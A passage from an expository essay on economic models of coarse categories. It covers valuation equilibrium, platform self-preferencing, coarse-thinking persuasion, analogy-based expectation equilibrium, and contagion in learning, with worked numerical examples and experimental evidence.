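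According to the theorem, if this covariance is zero or negative for every pair of categories, at all valuations within the range of possible payoffs, there is exactly one steady state, and the learner reaches it with probability 1 from any starting point. To see why, suppose Bordeaux is the most overvalued category, at 0.3 above its steady-state value. If every category were overvalued by 0.3, her choices and the averages would be the same as in the steady state. The other categories are overvalued by less, and under the covariance condition, less attractive rivals cannot raise Bordeaux's average. Its average is therefore no higher than its steady-state value, so its valuation falls. The same argument works in reverse for the most undervalued category, so the largest error keeps shrinking.

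Such feedback can also arise without single-category occasions. Suppose Rioja yields 2 on lists with one other region and 0 on lists with two others, while the other two regions always yield 1. Suppose also that Rioja is paired equally often with each of the other regions on the shorter lists. A given rival then displaces more of the bad Rioja than of the good, so the condition holds.

### Lasting indifference and self-confirming rankings

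Two further theorems generalise the results for z = 11/3 and z = 0. Both assume that every category is sometimes the only one available, and that any two categories either compete in the same menu or are linked by a chain of shared menus. Jehiel and Satpathy then add the same amount to the payoffs of all singleton menus.

If the bonus is large enough, the learner has one steady state at every sensitivity and always reaches it. As sensitivity grows, at least two categories tie on some menu, and she continues to choose both. If each menu had a single best category, the lowest-ranked category would be chosen only when it was alone, so its valuation would include the whole bonus. A category that beat it on some menu would also be chosen without the bonus, so its valuation would include only part of the bonus. With a large enough bonus, the lowest-ranked category would then have the higher valuation,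 which contradicts the ranking.

The bonus may arise because a person who dislikes comparing regions enjoys a meal more when she has nothing to compare, even if the wine is no better. In this model, that extra enjoyment alone could make her indifferent between regions that she would rank clearly if she judged them only on shared lists.

If singleton menus are bad enough, however, a low valuation can sustain itself. When she rarely chooses a category over its rivals, its valuation comes mostly from its worst occasions and so stays low. If every pair of categories also sometimes forms a menu of its own, each category is ranked last in at least one self-confirming ranking. At high sensitivity, there is a stable steady state close to each of these rankings.

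Both results become stronger if all singleton menus are equally likely and adding a category never makes a menu less likely. Both conditions hold, for instance, when all menus are equally likely. A large bonus then makes all categories tie, and a large enough penalty makes every possible ranking self-confirming. With three regions there are six such rankings, and with ten there are 3,628,800. Two diners with the same tastes and the same restaurants could permanently disagree about almost every comparison, each with a lifetime of experience that supports their own ranking.

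### Which rankings survive rare exploration

Valuation equilibrium does not specify how the learner values a category she never chooses. Under the logit rule, she still tries such a category occasionally, so it has an average payoff. These choices become very rare as her sensitivity grows, but the average still depends on which menus they come from.

Jehiel and Satpathy give an example with two equally likely menus. On the first, A yields 0.6 and C yields 1. On the second, B yields 0.4 and C yields 0. From experience, the learner values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. If she values C at less than 0.4, she chooses A on the first menu and B on the second, and any such value of C gives a valuation equilibrium.

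Now suppose her sensitivity is 20 and her valuation of C is close to 0. Choosing C means giving up 0.6 in valuation on the first menu but only 0.4 on the second. Under the logit rule, she therefore chooses C about e^(20 × 0.2), or 55, times as often on the second menu as on the first. About 98% of her few experiences with C yield 0, so her average payoff from C is about 0.02, and this average tends to 0 as sensitivity grows. Of all the equilibria with these choices, only the one with valuations (0.6, 0.4, 0) survives.

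Jehiel and Satpathy call the general requirement closest-loss consistency. A category's loss on a menu is the gap between its valuation and that of the category the decision maker chooses there. Each category's valuation must equal its average payoff on the menus where its loss is smallest, weighted by the probabilities of those menus. For a category that she regularly chooses, the smallest loss is zero, and these are the menus where she chooses it.

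The theorem concerns strict equilibria, in which each menu has a single best category and no two of the chosen categories tie. Such an equilibrium is a limit of steady states under the logit rule if and only if it satisfies closest-loss consistency. When it does, the steady states near it are stable once sensitivity is high enough, because a small change in valuations does not alter which menus are closest. Each category's average therefore barely moves, and its valuation returns toward that average.

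The requirement eliminates some beliefs that persist only for lack of evidence. When every list has both regions, for example, the diner can no longer believe that Chianti is worthless. Her valuation of Chianti must equal its payoff on the shared list, so she switches to it if it is the better wine. But the requirement does not eliminate the mistake in the wine example with z = 0, where each region has a list to itself. The diner regularly chooses both regions there, so the ranking with Chianti on top meets the requirement.

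### A cycle in an unchanging environment

Three categories are enough for learning never to settle. In Jehiel and Satpathy's example, A contains one option and B and C contain two each. The three menus are equally likely:

| Menu | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| A and B | A pays 0, B pays 1 |
| B and C | B pays −1, C pays 3/2 |
| C only | C pays −3/4 |

A different option represents B on each menu, so B is good when the alternative is A and bad when the alternative is C. Let a be the chance that the learner chooses A from the first menu and c the chance that she chooses C from the second. A's average is always 0, B's is (c − a)/(2 − a − c), and C's is (1.5c − 0.75)/(1 + c).

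If a and c are both 1/2, all three averages are 0, which makes her indifferent and so consistent with choosing at random. This is the only steady state at any sensitivity. The next table gives the averages that some other choice probabilities would produce, and the direction in which they push her:

| a | c | Average of B | Average of C | What she does more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.43 | 0 | chooses C over B |
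| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.25 | chooses B over A |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0 | chooses B over C |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.23 | −0.38 | chooses A over B |

In the first row she usually prefers A to B, so she misses most of B's good payoffs and B looks bad. She turns to C, so she avoids most of B's bad payoffs, and B's average recovers. She then returns to B on both menus. She now sees B's bad payoffs again, while she misses C's good payoffs and sees mainly the poor payoff C gives when it is the only option. Once B's average has fallen again, she goes back to A and the cycle repeats.

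Whether the swings grow or die out depends on sensitivity. If b and k are the valuations of B and C, and both are close to 0, the logit rule gives a ≈ 1/2 − βb/4 and c ≈ 1/2 + β(k − b)/4. Putting these into the formulas gives an average of about βk/4 for B and β(k − b)/4 for C. A higher valuation of C raises the average of B, while a higher valuation of B lowers the average of C, which produces the swings. A higher valuation of C also raises C's own average. Each valuation moves towards its average, and the size of a small swing changes at the rate β/8 − 1, so it shrinks when sensitivity is below 8 and grows when sensitivity is above 8. This threshold does not require extreme behaviour, since at a sensitivity of 8, someone who values one category 0.1 above another chooses it 69% of the time.

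Above the threshold, the learner's valuations and choice probabilities approach a repeating cycle with probability 1, from any starting point. If A pays 0.01 instead of 0, she still cycles at every high enough sensitivity, even if all the payoffs and menu probabilities change slightly. But if A pays slightly less than 0, there is also a stable outcome at high sensitivity in which she nearly always chooses B when it is available. In that outcome, B averages about 0, slightly more than A pays.

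Cycling requires at least three categories and five options. Learning always settles when there are only two categories, or when only one category's average depends on the learner's choices. A category's average can depend on those choices only if the category contains more than one option, so cycling requires at least two such categories. Removing any one of the three menus from the example also ends the cycle.

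The cycle is much harder to see than the theorem may suggest, because learning slows down and each turn takes longer than the one before. For most of that time, an observer would think the learner had made up her mind. For sensitivities just above 8, the equations imply that each turn ends at a round number about e^(2π/√3), or 38, times that at which the previous turn ended. If one turn ends at round 1,000, the next ends near round 38,000 and the one after that near round 1.4 million.

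### What the theorems assume and what people do

The learner in these theorems never changes her categories, which is a strong assumption in the problems where it matters most. The diner with z = 11/3 might eventually notice that Bordeaux is always worse on shared lists and start keeping separate records. Jehiel and Satpathy leave the question of when people revise their categories to future research.

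The theorems also assume that menus arrive independently of each other and of her past choices. A real diner who comes to like Bordeaux may seek out restaurants that specialise in it, and restaurants may change their lists in response to what sells. Her valuations would then affect which lists she sees as well as what she orders. The theorems further assume that she gives old and new experiences equal weight and that her sensitivity stays fixed while she learns.

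The closest experiment predates these theorems. In *Multi-state choices with aggregate feedback on unfamiliar alternatives*, Jehiel and Singh (2021) had groups of 20 participants choose between urns for 70 rounds. In one situation participants chose between a blue urn and a red urn, and in the other between a green urn and a different red urn. A black ball earned money and a white one earned nothing. The blue urn had 3 black balls out of 10 and the green urn had 7. Before starting, participants saw the results of 100 draws from each of these two urns. All they knew about the red urns was that the two might differ and that their contents would not change.

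After each round, participants learned how often the whole group had chosen each colour and how many black balls each colour had produced, with the two red urns combined. Suppose the red urn has 4 black balls out of 10 in the blue situation and 8 out of 10 in the green one, and red is the better choice in both. If people choose both red urns equally often, red appears to produce a black ball 60% of the time, which is less than green. They therefore stop choosing red in the green situation, after which red appears to produce one only 40% of the time. That is still better than blue but worse than green, so people stay in this valuation equilibrium and never go back to the best urn.

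Jehiel and Singh varied the contents of the red urns in three treatments. Choices stabilised well before the last round, and the most common were those of the valuation equilibrium rather than the best available. A model in which people keep one valuation for red explained the choices better than one in which they use Bayes' rule to work out which red urn the results came from. Participants did not avoid red because of its ambiguous record. They did better in the long run when they received separate results for each red urn.

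This is good evidence that people pool experiences in the way the theory assumes, at least when they receive feedback that is already pooled, but weaker evidence that they would create such categories themselves. The experiment cannot test the theorems about indifference and multiple rankings, because red always had a rival and the experimenters had no single-category payoff to raise or lower. It also could not have produced a cycle, because red was the only category whose average depended on people's choices. Participants learned from the whole group's results and found out their own earnings only at the end, whereas the diner learns only from the bottles she orders.

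## The cost of coarse categories and how sellers can use them

Someone who keeps one valuation per category can get a lower payoff than she could for two reasons. The best category may differ between menus in a way that no single set of valuations can reproduce, or suitable valuations may exist but averaging past payoffs leads her to different ones. Jehiel and Satpathy separate these losses by comparing her with a hypothetical chooser who has the same categories but knows all the average payoffs.

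### The informed chooser

The informed chooser knows how often each menu occurs and what each category pays there on average. Like the learner, he gives each category one score for all menus, picks the available category with the highest score and takes one of its options at random. But he can set the scores however he likes, and they need not equal any average payoff. Only their order matters, so he looks for the ranking R with the highest value of

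W(R) = Σ p(ω) π(top(R, ω), ω),

where top(R, ω) is the category on menu ω that R ranks highest. As before, p(ω) is the probability of the menu and π the category's average payoff there. Choosing by the logit rule instead would not help him. It is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random before seeing the menu, and an average over several rankings cannot exceed the best of them.

If each menu has a single best category, we can test whether one ranking picks the best category on every menu by drawing an arrow from each menu's best category to the others on that menu. If the arrows from all the menus together never form a cycle, some ranking agrees with all of them, so one score per category is enough to choose correctly on every menu. If they do form a cycle, every ranking is wrong on at least one menu.

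The earlier example with three equally likely wine lists contains such a cycle, because Bordeaux beats Chianti, Chianti beats Rioja and Rioja beats Bordeaux, each time by 1 to 0. A diner with separate scores for each list could earn 1 every evening, but the best single ranking is right on only two of the three lists and earns 2/3 on average. Under the logit rule, she becomes indifferent between the regions and earns 1/2 on average. She therefore loses 1/2 in total, 1/3 from having one score per region and 1/6 from the way she learns the scores.

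In the example with Bordeaux and Chianti, the whole loss comes from learning, because ranking Bordeaux first is right on the only list that offers a choice. When wine on single-region lists is worth 0 and the diner has locked in to Chianti, she loses 1 on every shared list, or 1/3 per evening, since a third of all lists are shared. When wine on single-region lists is worth 11/3, she orders Chianti from a third of the shared lists and loses 1/9 per evening. She drinks the same wine on single-region evenings under every ranking, so those evenings affect which ranking she learns but not which ranking is best.

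### When no average gives the right order

The diner could avoid this loss without keeping more scores. If she left single-region lists out of her averages, she would value Bordeaux at 2 and Chianti at 1 and always order correctly. This suggests that a learner with coarse categories might only need to weight her experiences better.

Jehiel and Satpathy prove that reweighting does not always work. They return to the two equally likely menus that they used to study rare exploration:

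| Menu | Payoffs | Choice under the best ranking | Choice under payoff averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A pays 0.6, C pays 1 | C, for 1 | A, for 0.6 |
| B and C | B pays 0.4, C pays 0 | B, for 0.4 | B, for 0.4 |
| Average payoff | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The best ranking puts B first, C second and A last. Following it gives the learner the better category on both menus, so the categories alone cause no loss. But A always yields 0.6 and B always yields 0.4, so A's average is higher than B's however she weights her experiences, while the best ranking places B above A.

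Adjusting the weights can change only C's valuation, which may end up anywhere between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.6, she chooses C from both menus and earns 0.5. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, she chooses A from the first menu and C from the second, and earns 0.3. If it is below 0.4, she chooses A from the first and B from the second, and earns 0.5.

Choosing at random does not help either. Let u be her chance of choosing C over A, and w her chance of choosing C over B. Her average payoff is

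½(0.6 + 0.4u) + ½(0.4 − 0.4w) = 0.5 + 0.2(u − w).

If she values A above B and is more likely to choose a category when she values the other one less, u cannot be larger than w, so she earns at most 0.5.

The theorem therefore covers any learner who uses the same choice rule on every menu and who, if a category always pays the same amount, eventually values it at that amount. She may weight her experiences by menu, date or payoff size, and may even choose the weights with full knowledge of the problem. The loss persists if all the payoffs and menu probabilities change slightly.

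The scores behind the best ranking are priorities, and they need not be believable estimates of a category's payoff. Jehiel and Satpathy give a condition under which they can be both. If a chain of arrows leads from one category to another, the first category's highest average payoff across menus must exceed the last category's lowest. The condition fails in the example with categories A, B and C, because arrows lead from B to C and from C to A, but B never yields more than 0.4 and A never yields less than 0.6. It holds in the wine example, which is why leaving out some of the lists was enough.

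A learner could avoid the theorem's result by keeping a separate valuation for each category on each menu, or by trying whole rankings and recording the payoff from each, but both methods become impractical with many categories. The theorem also shows only that averaging fails in some problems, not that it fails in most.

### Hiding a rival to sell a brand

If a learner's valuations depend on which menus she sees, a seller who controls the menus can influence those valuations. Jehiel and Satpathy apply this idea to an online marketplace that sells its own brand alongside a competitor's products. The platform can make its own brand prominent, which in the model means the consumer does not consider the competitor on that occasion.

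In a numerical example, the brand has two products, one worth 4 to the consumer and the other worth 0. On each occasion the brand offers one of them with equal probability. The competitor's product is always worth 3, and shopping elsewhere is worth 2.5. Prices are fixed, and the platform earns 1 whenever it sells one of its own products. The consumer keeps one valuation each for the brand, the competitor and shopping elsewhere, and she responds strongly to differences between these valuations.

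If consumers knew which product was on offer, the platform would gain nothing by hiding the competitor. They would buy the good product even if they could see the competitor, and they would never buy the bad one. If consumers judge the brand as a whole and the platform hides nothing, the brand averages 2, so they always buy from the competitor, even when the brand's good product is available.

Now suppose the platform hides the competitor only when its good product is on offer. If the consumer bought the brand only on those occasions, it would always be worth 4 to her. She would then value it above the competitor and also buy it when the competitor was in view, which is when she gets the bad product. If she always bought the brand, its average would fall back to 2 and she would return to the competitor. Her valuations settle where the brand and the competitor tie. If q is her chance of buying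 the bad product when it is on offer, then

(4 + 0 × q)/(1 + q) = 3, so q = 1/3.

At a valuation of 3, the brand is better than shopping elsewhere, so she buys the good product every time it is on offer and the bad one a third of the time. The platform gets two thirds of all sales, although it never hides the competitor when it offers the bad product.

The consumer's average payoff is still 3, the same as when she always bought from the competitor, so the competitor bears the loss. But while the platform hides the competitor in this way, she could earn 3.5 by buying the brand only when she doesn't see the competitor. She cannot learn to follow this rule, because the brand would then average 4 and she would start choosing it over the competitor.

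The platform can earn more by randomising. Suppose it always hides the competitor when the good product is on offer, and hides it with probability t when the bad product is on offer. Up to t = 1/3 this changes nothing, because it only replaces purchases the consumer would have made anyway. Above 1/3, the brand's average falls below 3, so she buys from the competitor whenever she sees it. When she doesn't see it, she still buys the brand as long as its average, 4/(1 + t), is above 2.5, which requires t to be below 0.6.

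| When the platform hides the competitor | Purchase rate, good product | Purchase rate, bad product | Valuation of the brand | Platform's profit | Consumer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| good product only | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| good product always, bad product half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| good product always, bad product just under 60% of the time | 1 | almost 0.6 | just above 2.5 | almost 0.80 | about 2.60 |
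| always | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

Randomising therefore raises the platform's profit and leaves the consumer worse off. It also harms consumers who can tell the two products apart. When the platform hides the competitor and offers the bad product, these consumers get 2.5 by shopping elsewhere instead of 3 from the competitor.

If prominence is expensive, the platform may go back to the simpler policy of hiding the competitor only for the good product. When prominence costs 2/3 each time, this policy leaves a net profit of 0.33, compared with about 0.27 for the randomised policy. The consumer's payoff then returns to 3.

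A legal limit on how often the platform may hide the competitor would not necessarily protect consumers. Suppose the limit is half of all occasions, which is how often the platform hides the competitor under the good-product-only policy. If the platform's margin on the bad product is more than nine times its margin on the good one, it can earn more by hiding the competitor on about 63% of the good product's occasions and 37% of the bad one's. The consumer's payoff would then fall to about 2.76. Such a difference in margins is extreme, but the example shows that which products a platform promotes can matter as much as how often it promotes them.

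These results are theoretical, and Jehiel and Satpathy do not test whether consumers learn about marketplace brands this way. Real platforms usually rank competitors lower instead of hiding them. The model also assumes that consumers never start to distinguish the products and that they buy often enough for their valuations to settle.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record a panel of shoppers' searches. Amazon's brands ranked higher than observably similar products, with 30% to 60% of the prominence that Amazon gives to sponsored products. This supports the model's assumption that platforms favour their own brands, but not its assumption about learning.

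Such prominence may not harm shoppers. In a field experiment reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's brands from shoppers on its site. The shoppers switched to products that were similar in most observable ways, and did not search more or become more likely to shop at other retailers. Using a model of demand, Farronato and colleagues also estimate that moving Amazon's brands down the search results would not make consumers better off, because some of them particularly like these brands.

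That estimate does not contradict Jehiel and Satpathy, since in their example the good-product-only policy also leaves the consumer's payoff unchanged. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from purchases alone, because a consumer who overvalues a brand's weaker products after experience with its better ones looks like someone who simply likes the brand. A direct test would vary which of a brand's products people try first and observe whether they then buy its weaker ones.

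### Borrowing meaning from another situation

A seller can also exploit categories without changing what anyone experiences. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, model people who group situations into categories and interpret a message the same way in every situation in a category. For example, Alberto Culver advertised a shampoo containing some silk with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle". A company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. But silkiness is a good quality in hair, so people who group shampoo with hair may treat silk as a good quality in shampoo too.

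In the model, a coarse thinker who receives message m estimates quality as

E(q | m, C) = Σ P(s | C) E(q | m, s),

where the sum runs over the situations s in category C. E(q | m, s) is what a person who kept the situations apart would conclude from the message in situation s, and P(s | C) is that situation's share of the category. Suppose silkiness moves the estimated quality of hair from −10 to 10, silk says nothing about shampoo, and hair makes up 30% of the category. Adding silk then raises the coarse thinker's estimate of the shampoo from −3 to 3. The producer gains from adding it if it costs less than this six-point rise is worth.

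Mullainathan and colleagues call this effect transference. It is weaker for products that people think about a lot, because such a product makes up more of its own category. If hair were only 10% of the category, silk would raise the estimate by two points instead of six.

A message can also change which category people use, an effect called framing in the model. The car rental company Avis was smaller than its rival Hertz, and advertised with the slogan "We are number two. We try harder." Being second counts against Avis if people group it with losers, but in its favor if they group it with underdogs. The slogan can improve people's opinion of Avis by changing how they interpret a fact they already knew, even if it contains no information about the cars. In the model, people pick the category that seems most likely given what they have seen, and then ignore the others.

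The same mechanism can create a brand out of identical products. Suppose a producer sells the same American wine under two labels. Four fifths of buyers know that the label means nothing and will pay €10 for either. The rest group American wine with French wine, so they will pay €12 for a "Burgundy" but only €7 for a "table wine". If the producer labels everything as table wine and charges €10, only the informed buyers purchase it, and revenue is €8 per potential buyer. If it labels some of the wine Burgundy and sells that at €12, revenue rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = €10.40. The Burgundy label is therefore worth up to €2.40 per potential buyer.

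Mullainathan and colleagues compared prices for two cheap Californian wines from the producer Peter Vella. The one called Burgundy cost $12.60 on average and the one called Delicious Red cost $11.87, although the Burgundy contained no pinot noir, the grape used in red Burgundy. They acknowledge that the Burgundy may be better for some reason they could not check.

### Evidence that empty messages persuade

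Experiments that Mullainathan and colleagues cite support the idea behind the model. In one, people preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" even after the experimenters told them this feature was irrelevant. In another, people estimated the average temperature on 48 days of the year. They underestimated differences between days in the same month and overestimated differences between days in neighbouring months, as if each month were a category with its own temperature.

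The main evidence in "Coarse Thinking and Persuasion" comes from mutual fund advertising. The paper assumes that an advertisement showing past returns makes investors think of a fund as an opportunity to grab, while one without returns makes them think of it as professional advice. Given its further assumptions about how investors read market news, funds should report their returns after the market has risen and omit them after it has fallen, even if the funds beat the market.

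In a sample of 6,440 financial advertisements from *Business Week* and *Money*, covering roughly 1994 to 2003, the share of stock fund advertisements that included the fund's returns rose and fell with the previous quarter's market return. The correlation was above 0.7 in both magazines. Many of T. Rowe Price's funds beat the market in 2001 and 2002, but the company almost stopped advertising their returns.

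This pattern fits the model, but the data cover only one boom and one crash. T. Rowe Price also cut almost all of its stock fund advertising, so the lack of returns in its ads is only weak evidence that it chose to leave them out. And investors may see any loss as bad news, even when the fund lost less than the market.

A more recent experiment tests the effect of empty messages directly. Conlon and Kwon (2025), in *Beliefs from Cues*, fully described to participants a game in which a die is rolled seven times and each roll adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 points or subtracts 5 or 6. Some participants then watched an example game and estimated how often the final score is positive. They knew that the example was random and should not affect their answer. Even so, the average estimate was 58.9% after examples typical of positive scores and 39.8% after examples typical of negative ones. Examples that broke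 the rules, and so could never occur, also moved the average estimates, to 54.6% and 43.8% respectively.

Conlon and Kwon separately asked participants how similar different games were, and these ratings predicted how much each example changed beliefs. As the ratings implied, examples with even or odd final scores did not affect estimates of how often the score is even. The experiment shows that people can respond to a message they know to be uninformative, and that similarity helps explain how strongly they respond. But in Conlon and Kwon's model, examples change beliefs by bringing similar outcomes to mind. The experiment does not establish Mullainathan and colleagues' assumption that people apply one interpretation to a whole category.

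The difference affects what a seller would offer. In the coarse-thinking model, a seller can relabel a product without changing it. Conlon and Kwon also model a seller who designs the product and the cue together. A safe investment pays the same in every state, so no cue can make it look better. But a financial adviser can charge more for a risky, undiversified portfolio, such as one concentrated in technology shares, by reminding the client how well technology might do.

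## Grouping other players' situations in games

The diner who kept one average per wine region grouped her own options, but a player in a game can also group the situations in which other players act. A poker player may know that people bluff about a fifth of the time without knowing which hands they bluff with. *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (Jehiel, 2005) models players with this kind of knowledge. Each player sorts the other players' decision points into analogy classes. She knows how often each action occurs in a class as a whole and expects the same frequencies at every decision point in it. The decision points in a class must all offer the same actions, so that the frequencies have a clear meaning.

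An analogy-based expectation equilibrium meets two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is a best response to these expectations.
2. The expectations match actual play. For each class α,

m(α) = Σ P(h) σ(h) / Σ P(h),

where both sums run over the decision points h in the class. P(h) is the probability that play reaches h, σ(h) gives the probability of each action there, and m(α) is the expected behaviour in the class. Decision points that players reach often therefore count for more.

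The second condition has the same form as the one for valuation equilibrium, but it averages other players' actions instead of the player's own payoffs. If every decision point forms its own class, all expectations are correct and the result is a standard equilibrium. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) imagines a stream of newcomers who each play once, responding to summary statistics about earlier play. Their actions then enter the statistics that later newcomers receive. The equilibria are the steady states of this process, and every finite game has at least one.

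### Cooperation in a short centipede game

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to take the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or to pass. Suppose there are four decisions, and player 1 makes the first and third while player 2 makes the second and fourth.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at decision 1 | 2 | 0 |
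| Player 2 takes at decision 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1 takes at decision 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Player 2 takes at decision 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody takes | 6 | 4 |

Backward induction starts at the last decision, decision 4, where player 2 takes because 5 is more than 4. Player 1 foresees this and takes at decision 3, because 4 is more than 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 takes at decision 2 and player 1 takes at decision 1. The game ends at once, with payoffs of 2 and 0, although both players would earn more if they kept passing.

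Now suppose each player lumps the other's two decisions together, and that play runs to decision 4, where player 2 takes. Player 2 then passes once and takes once in every game, so player 1 knows only that player 2 passes half the time. At decision 3, taking gives her 4 and passing gives her an expected 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so she passes. At decision 1, taking gives her 2 and passing gives her an expected 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.75, so she passes there too. Player 2 sees that player 1 has always passed, so he passes at decision 2 and takes 5 at decision 4. These choices reproduce the statistics the players relied on, so they form an equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 for player 1 and 5 for player 2.

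Player 1 is right that player 2 passes half the time overall, but wrong about each of his decisions, because he always passes at the first and never at the second. Her mistake lowers her payoff by 1, because she could have taken 4 at decision 3. She still does better than under backward induction, because player 2 also groups her decisions together and so lets the game continue.

Taking at decision 1 is also an equilibrium with these classes, but stopping in the middle is not. If player 1 always took at decision 3, the record would contain only passes by player 2. She would then expect him to pass at decision 4 as well, which would give her 6 instead of 4, so she would not take. Jehiel notes that in longer games, too, taking occurs either early or very late. Late taking is also easier to sustain in longer games, because player 2's record contains a larger share of passes. With ten decisions,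 he passes at four of his five decisions and takes at the last.

### How a player's own moves affect her expectations

The average gives more weight to decision points that players reach often, so a player's own behaviour can change what she learns about others. Jehiel shows that this can force her to randomise even when no information is hidden. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right. Right always pays her 2. Left pays her 4 if player 2 answers "up" and 1 if he answers "down". Player 2 sees her choice and, given his own payoffs, answers left with "down" and right with "up".

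If she tracked his answers to each move separately, she would always choose right. Instead, she knows only how often he answers "up" overall. If she always goes right, she sees only "up", so she expects 4 from left and switches. If she always goes left, she sees only "down", so she expects 1 from left and switches back. In the only equilibrium, she goes left two thirds of the time. Player 2 then answers "up" a third of the time, so she expects 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 from left, the same as from right. Left actually gives her 1 each time, and her average payoff is 4/3. Like the diner who was indifferent between Bordeaux and Chianti, she mixes because always choosing one option would make her prefer the other.

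The weights also allow a common situation to shape behaviour in a rare one. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other person refuses. Standard theory predicts a very unequal offer, which the other person accepts, but people in experiments usually offer more. Economists usually attribute this to a concern for fairness. Jehiel instead suggests that proposers lump ultimatums together with ordinary bargaining, in which the other side can refuse and make a counter-offer. If bargaining is much more common, proposers see in the pooled record that people tend to reject unequal offers, so they make balanced offers in both situations. Both explanations predict generous offers, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

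### Experiments with several games

An experiment can separate pooled expectations from Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to what the others actually do in that game. Suppose two games are equally common, and players know which one they are in. In the first, a player's payoffs are:

| | Other player chooses a | Other player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses a | 3 | 4 |
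| She chooses b | 4 | 1 |

The second game is the same with the labels a and b exchanged. If everyone chooses a in the first game and b in the second, each action appears half the time in the pooled record. A player therefore expects a payoff of 3.5 from a and 2.5 from b in the first game, so everyone keeps choosing a. But the other player always chooses a in that game, so a player who switched to b would raise her payoff from 3 to 4. She would notice this if she kept a separate record for each game. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players choose a in the first game only three quarters of the time.

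In *Feedback spillover and analogy-based expectations* (Huck, Jehiel and Rutter, 2011), participants played two games equally often, as either row or column player. Some participants learned how people in the other role had behaved across both games combined, while others received separate figures for each game. Participants in further treatments received raw data on past play. When the feedback was pooled, behaviour settled at an analogy-based expectation equilibrium. When participants had the information to separate the games, either Nash equilibrium or the analogy-based equilibrium described long-run play better, depending on how accessible the information was.

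The result with pooled feedback has the same limit as Jehiel and Singh's urn experiment, because the experimenters did the pooling. The treatments with raw data are more informative because they suggest that people sometimes pool situations themselves when separating them takes effort. But two games can be pooled in only one way, so the experiment cannot show which grouping people would choose if there were more games.

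In *An experiment on learning in a multiple games environment*, Grimm and Mengel (2012) increased the number of games. In each of 100 rounds, participants faced a game drawn at random from a set of two or six. Each game had a unique Nash equilibrium, and play generally converged to it when there were only two games, when participants received extensive summary information, or both. It did not converge to the equilibrium with six games and little information. Participants carried lessons from one game to another, but they learned to play strategically equivalent games in the same way. Pooled expectations can produce this pattern, because someone with the same expectation in two equivalent games also has the same best response in both. However, a person who repeats an action across all games, equivalent or not, would also play equivalent games in the same way.

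Two other experiments test games with several moves. Jehiel reports that when Danz and colleagues (2016) told participants in a centipede game the overall rate of passing, play was closer to the analogy-based prediction than to Nash equilibrium. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) studied advisers who might want to mislead the person they advised, in an interaction where one period mattered more than the rest. If that person judges advisers by their average truthfulness, a dishonest adviser should tell the truth until the important period and then lie. Participants used this tactic far more often than the standard theory predicts, and it earned them more than other tactics did, although the theory implies that it should earn no more. Ettinger and Jehiel explain the wide variation in behaviour by assuming that only some participants reasoned coarsely.

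### How one action can spread through similar games

In these experiments, each game belongs to one fixed group. A player may instead predict behaviour in a new game from the past games most similar to it, as in case-based theory. The groups used for two similar games then overlap, which can have large effects. *Contagion through Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2008) analyses this kind of learning.

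An investment game illustrates the argument. Two people each decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. If θ is above 1, investing is always better, and if it is below 0, staying out is always better. If θ is between 0 and 1 and people consider the project in isolation, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out.

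Suppose people face a new project each time, with all values of θ from −0.5 to 1.5 equally likely. They predict what the other person will do from past projects whose θ was within 0.1 of the current one. Learning then proceeds in steps:

1. People invest in all projects with θ above 1, whatever they expect.
2. For a project with θ = 0.95, the similar projects range from 0.85 to 1.05. A quarter of them are above 1, so the other person invested in at least a quarter. Investing therefore seems to pay at least 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, and people invest.
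3. The same calculation works for every project down to about 0.92. Once people invest in all of these, it works down to 0.85, then 0.79, and so on.
4. The spread stops at 0.5. At the boundary, people invested in half of the similar projects, so investing seems to pay θ − 0.5, which is zero at θ = 0.5.
5. Staying out spreads upwards from 0 in the same way, and also stops at 0.5.

In the long run, people invest in every project with θ above 0.5 and in none below it. Two players would each gain 0.4 if both invested in a project with θ = 0.4, but they stay out because similar projects failed. If θ ranged only from 0.6 to 1.2, investment would spread to every project, even though most of them also have an equilibrium in which nobody invests.

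Steiner and Stewart prove that this kind of step-by-step elimination determines the long-run outcomes of learning in a large class of games. The elimination works even if people learn only from games almost identical to the current one. For example, counting only projects within 0.01 would slow the spread but lead to the same boundary.

Contagion requires the sets of similar games to overlap. If people sorted projects into fixed classes, such as 0.85 to 0.95, investing could not spread into that class, because nobody would use projects above 0.95 to predict behaviour in it. A gap in the range of projects would also stop the spread if it were wider than the distance over which people compare projects. Jehiel suggests that overlapping groups suit people who know the current situation and choose which data to consult, while fixed classes suit summaries that a third party compiles in advance.

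### Groupings fitted to the data

So far, the groups have been given or have followed from a measure of distance. In Jehiel and Weber's (2025) *Endogenous Clustering and Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium*, players form them from data on past play. A player can keep only a small number K of groups, so she groups the games so that the average of opponents' behaviour in each group predicts their behaviour in each game as accurately as possible. K-means clustering, a standard machine learning method, looks for such groups by repeatedly assigning each data point to the group with the nearest average and recalculating the averages.

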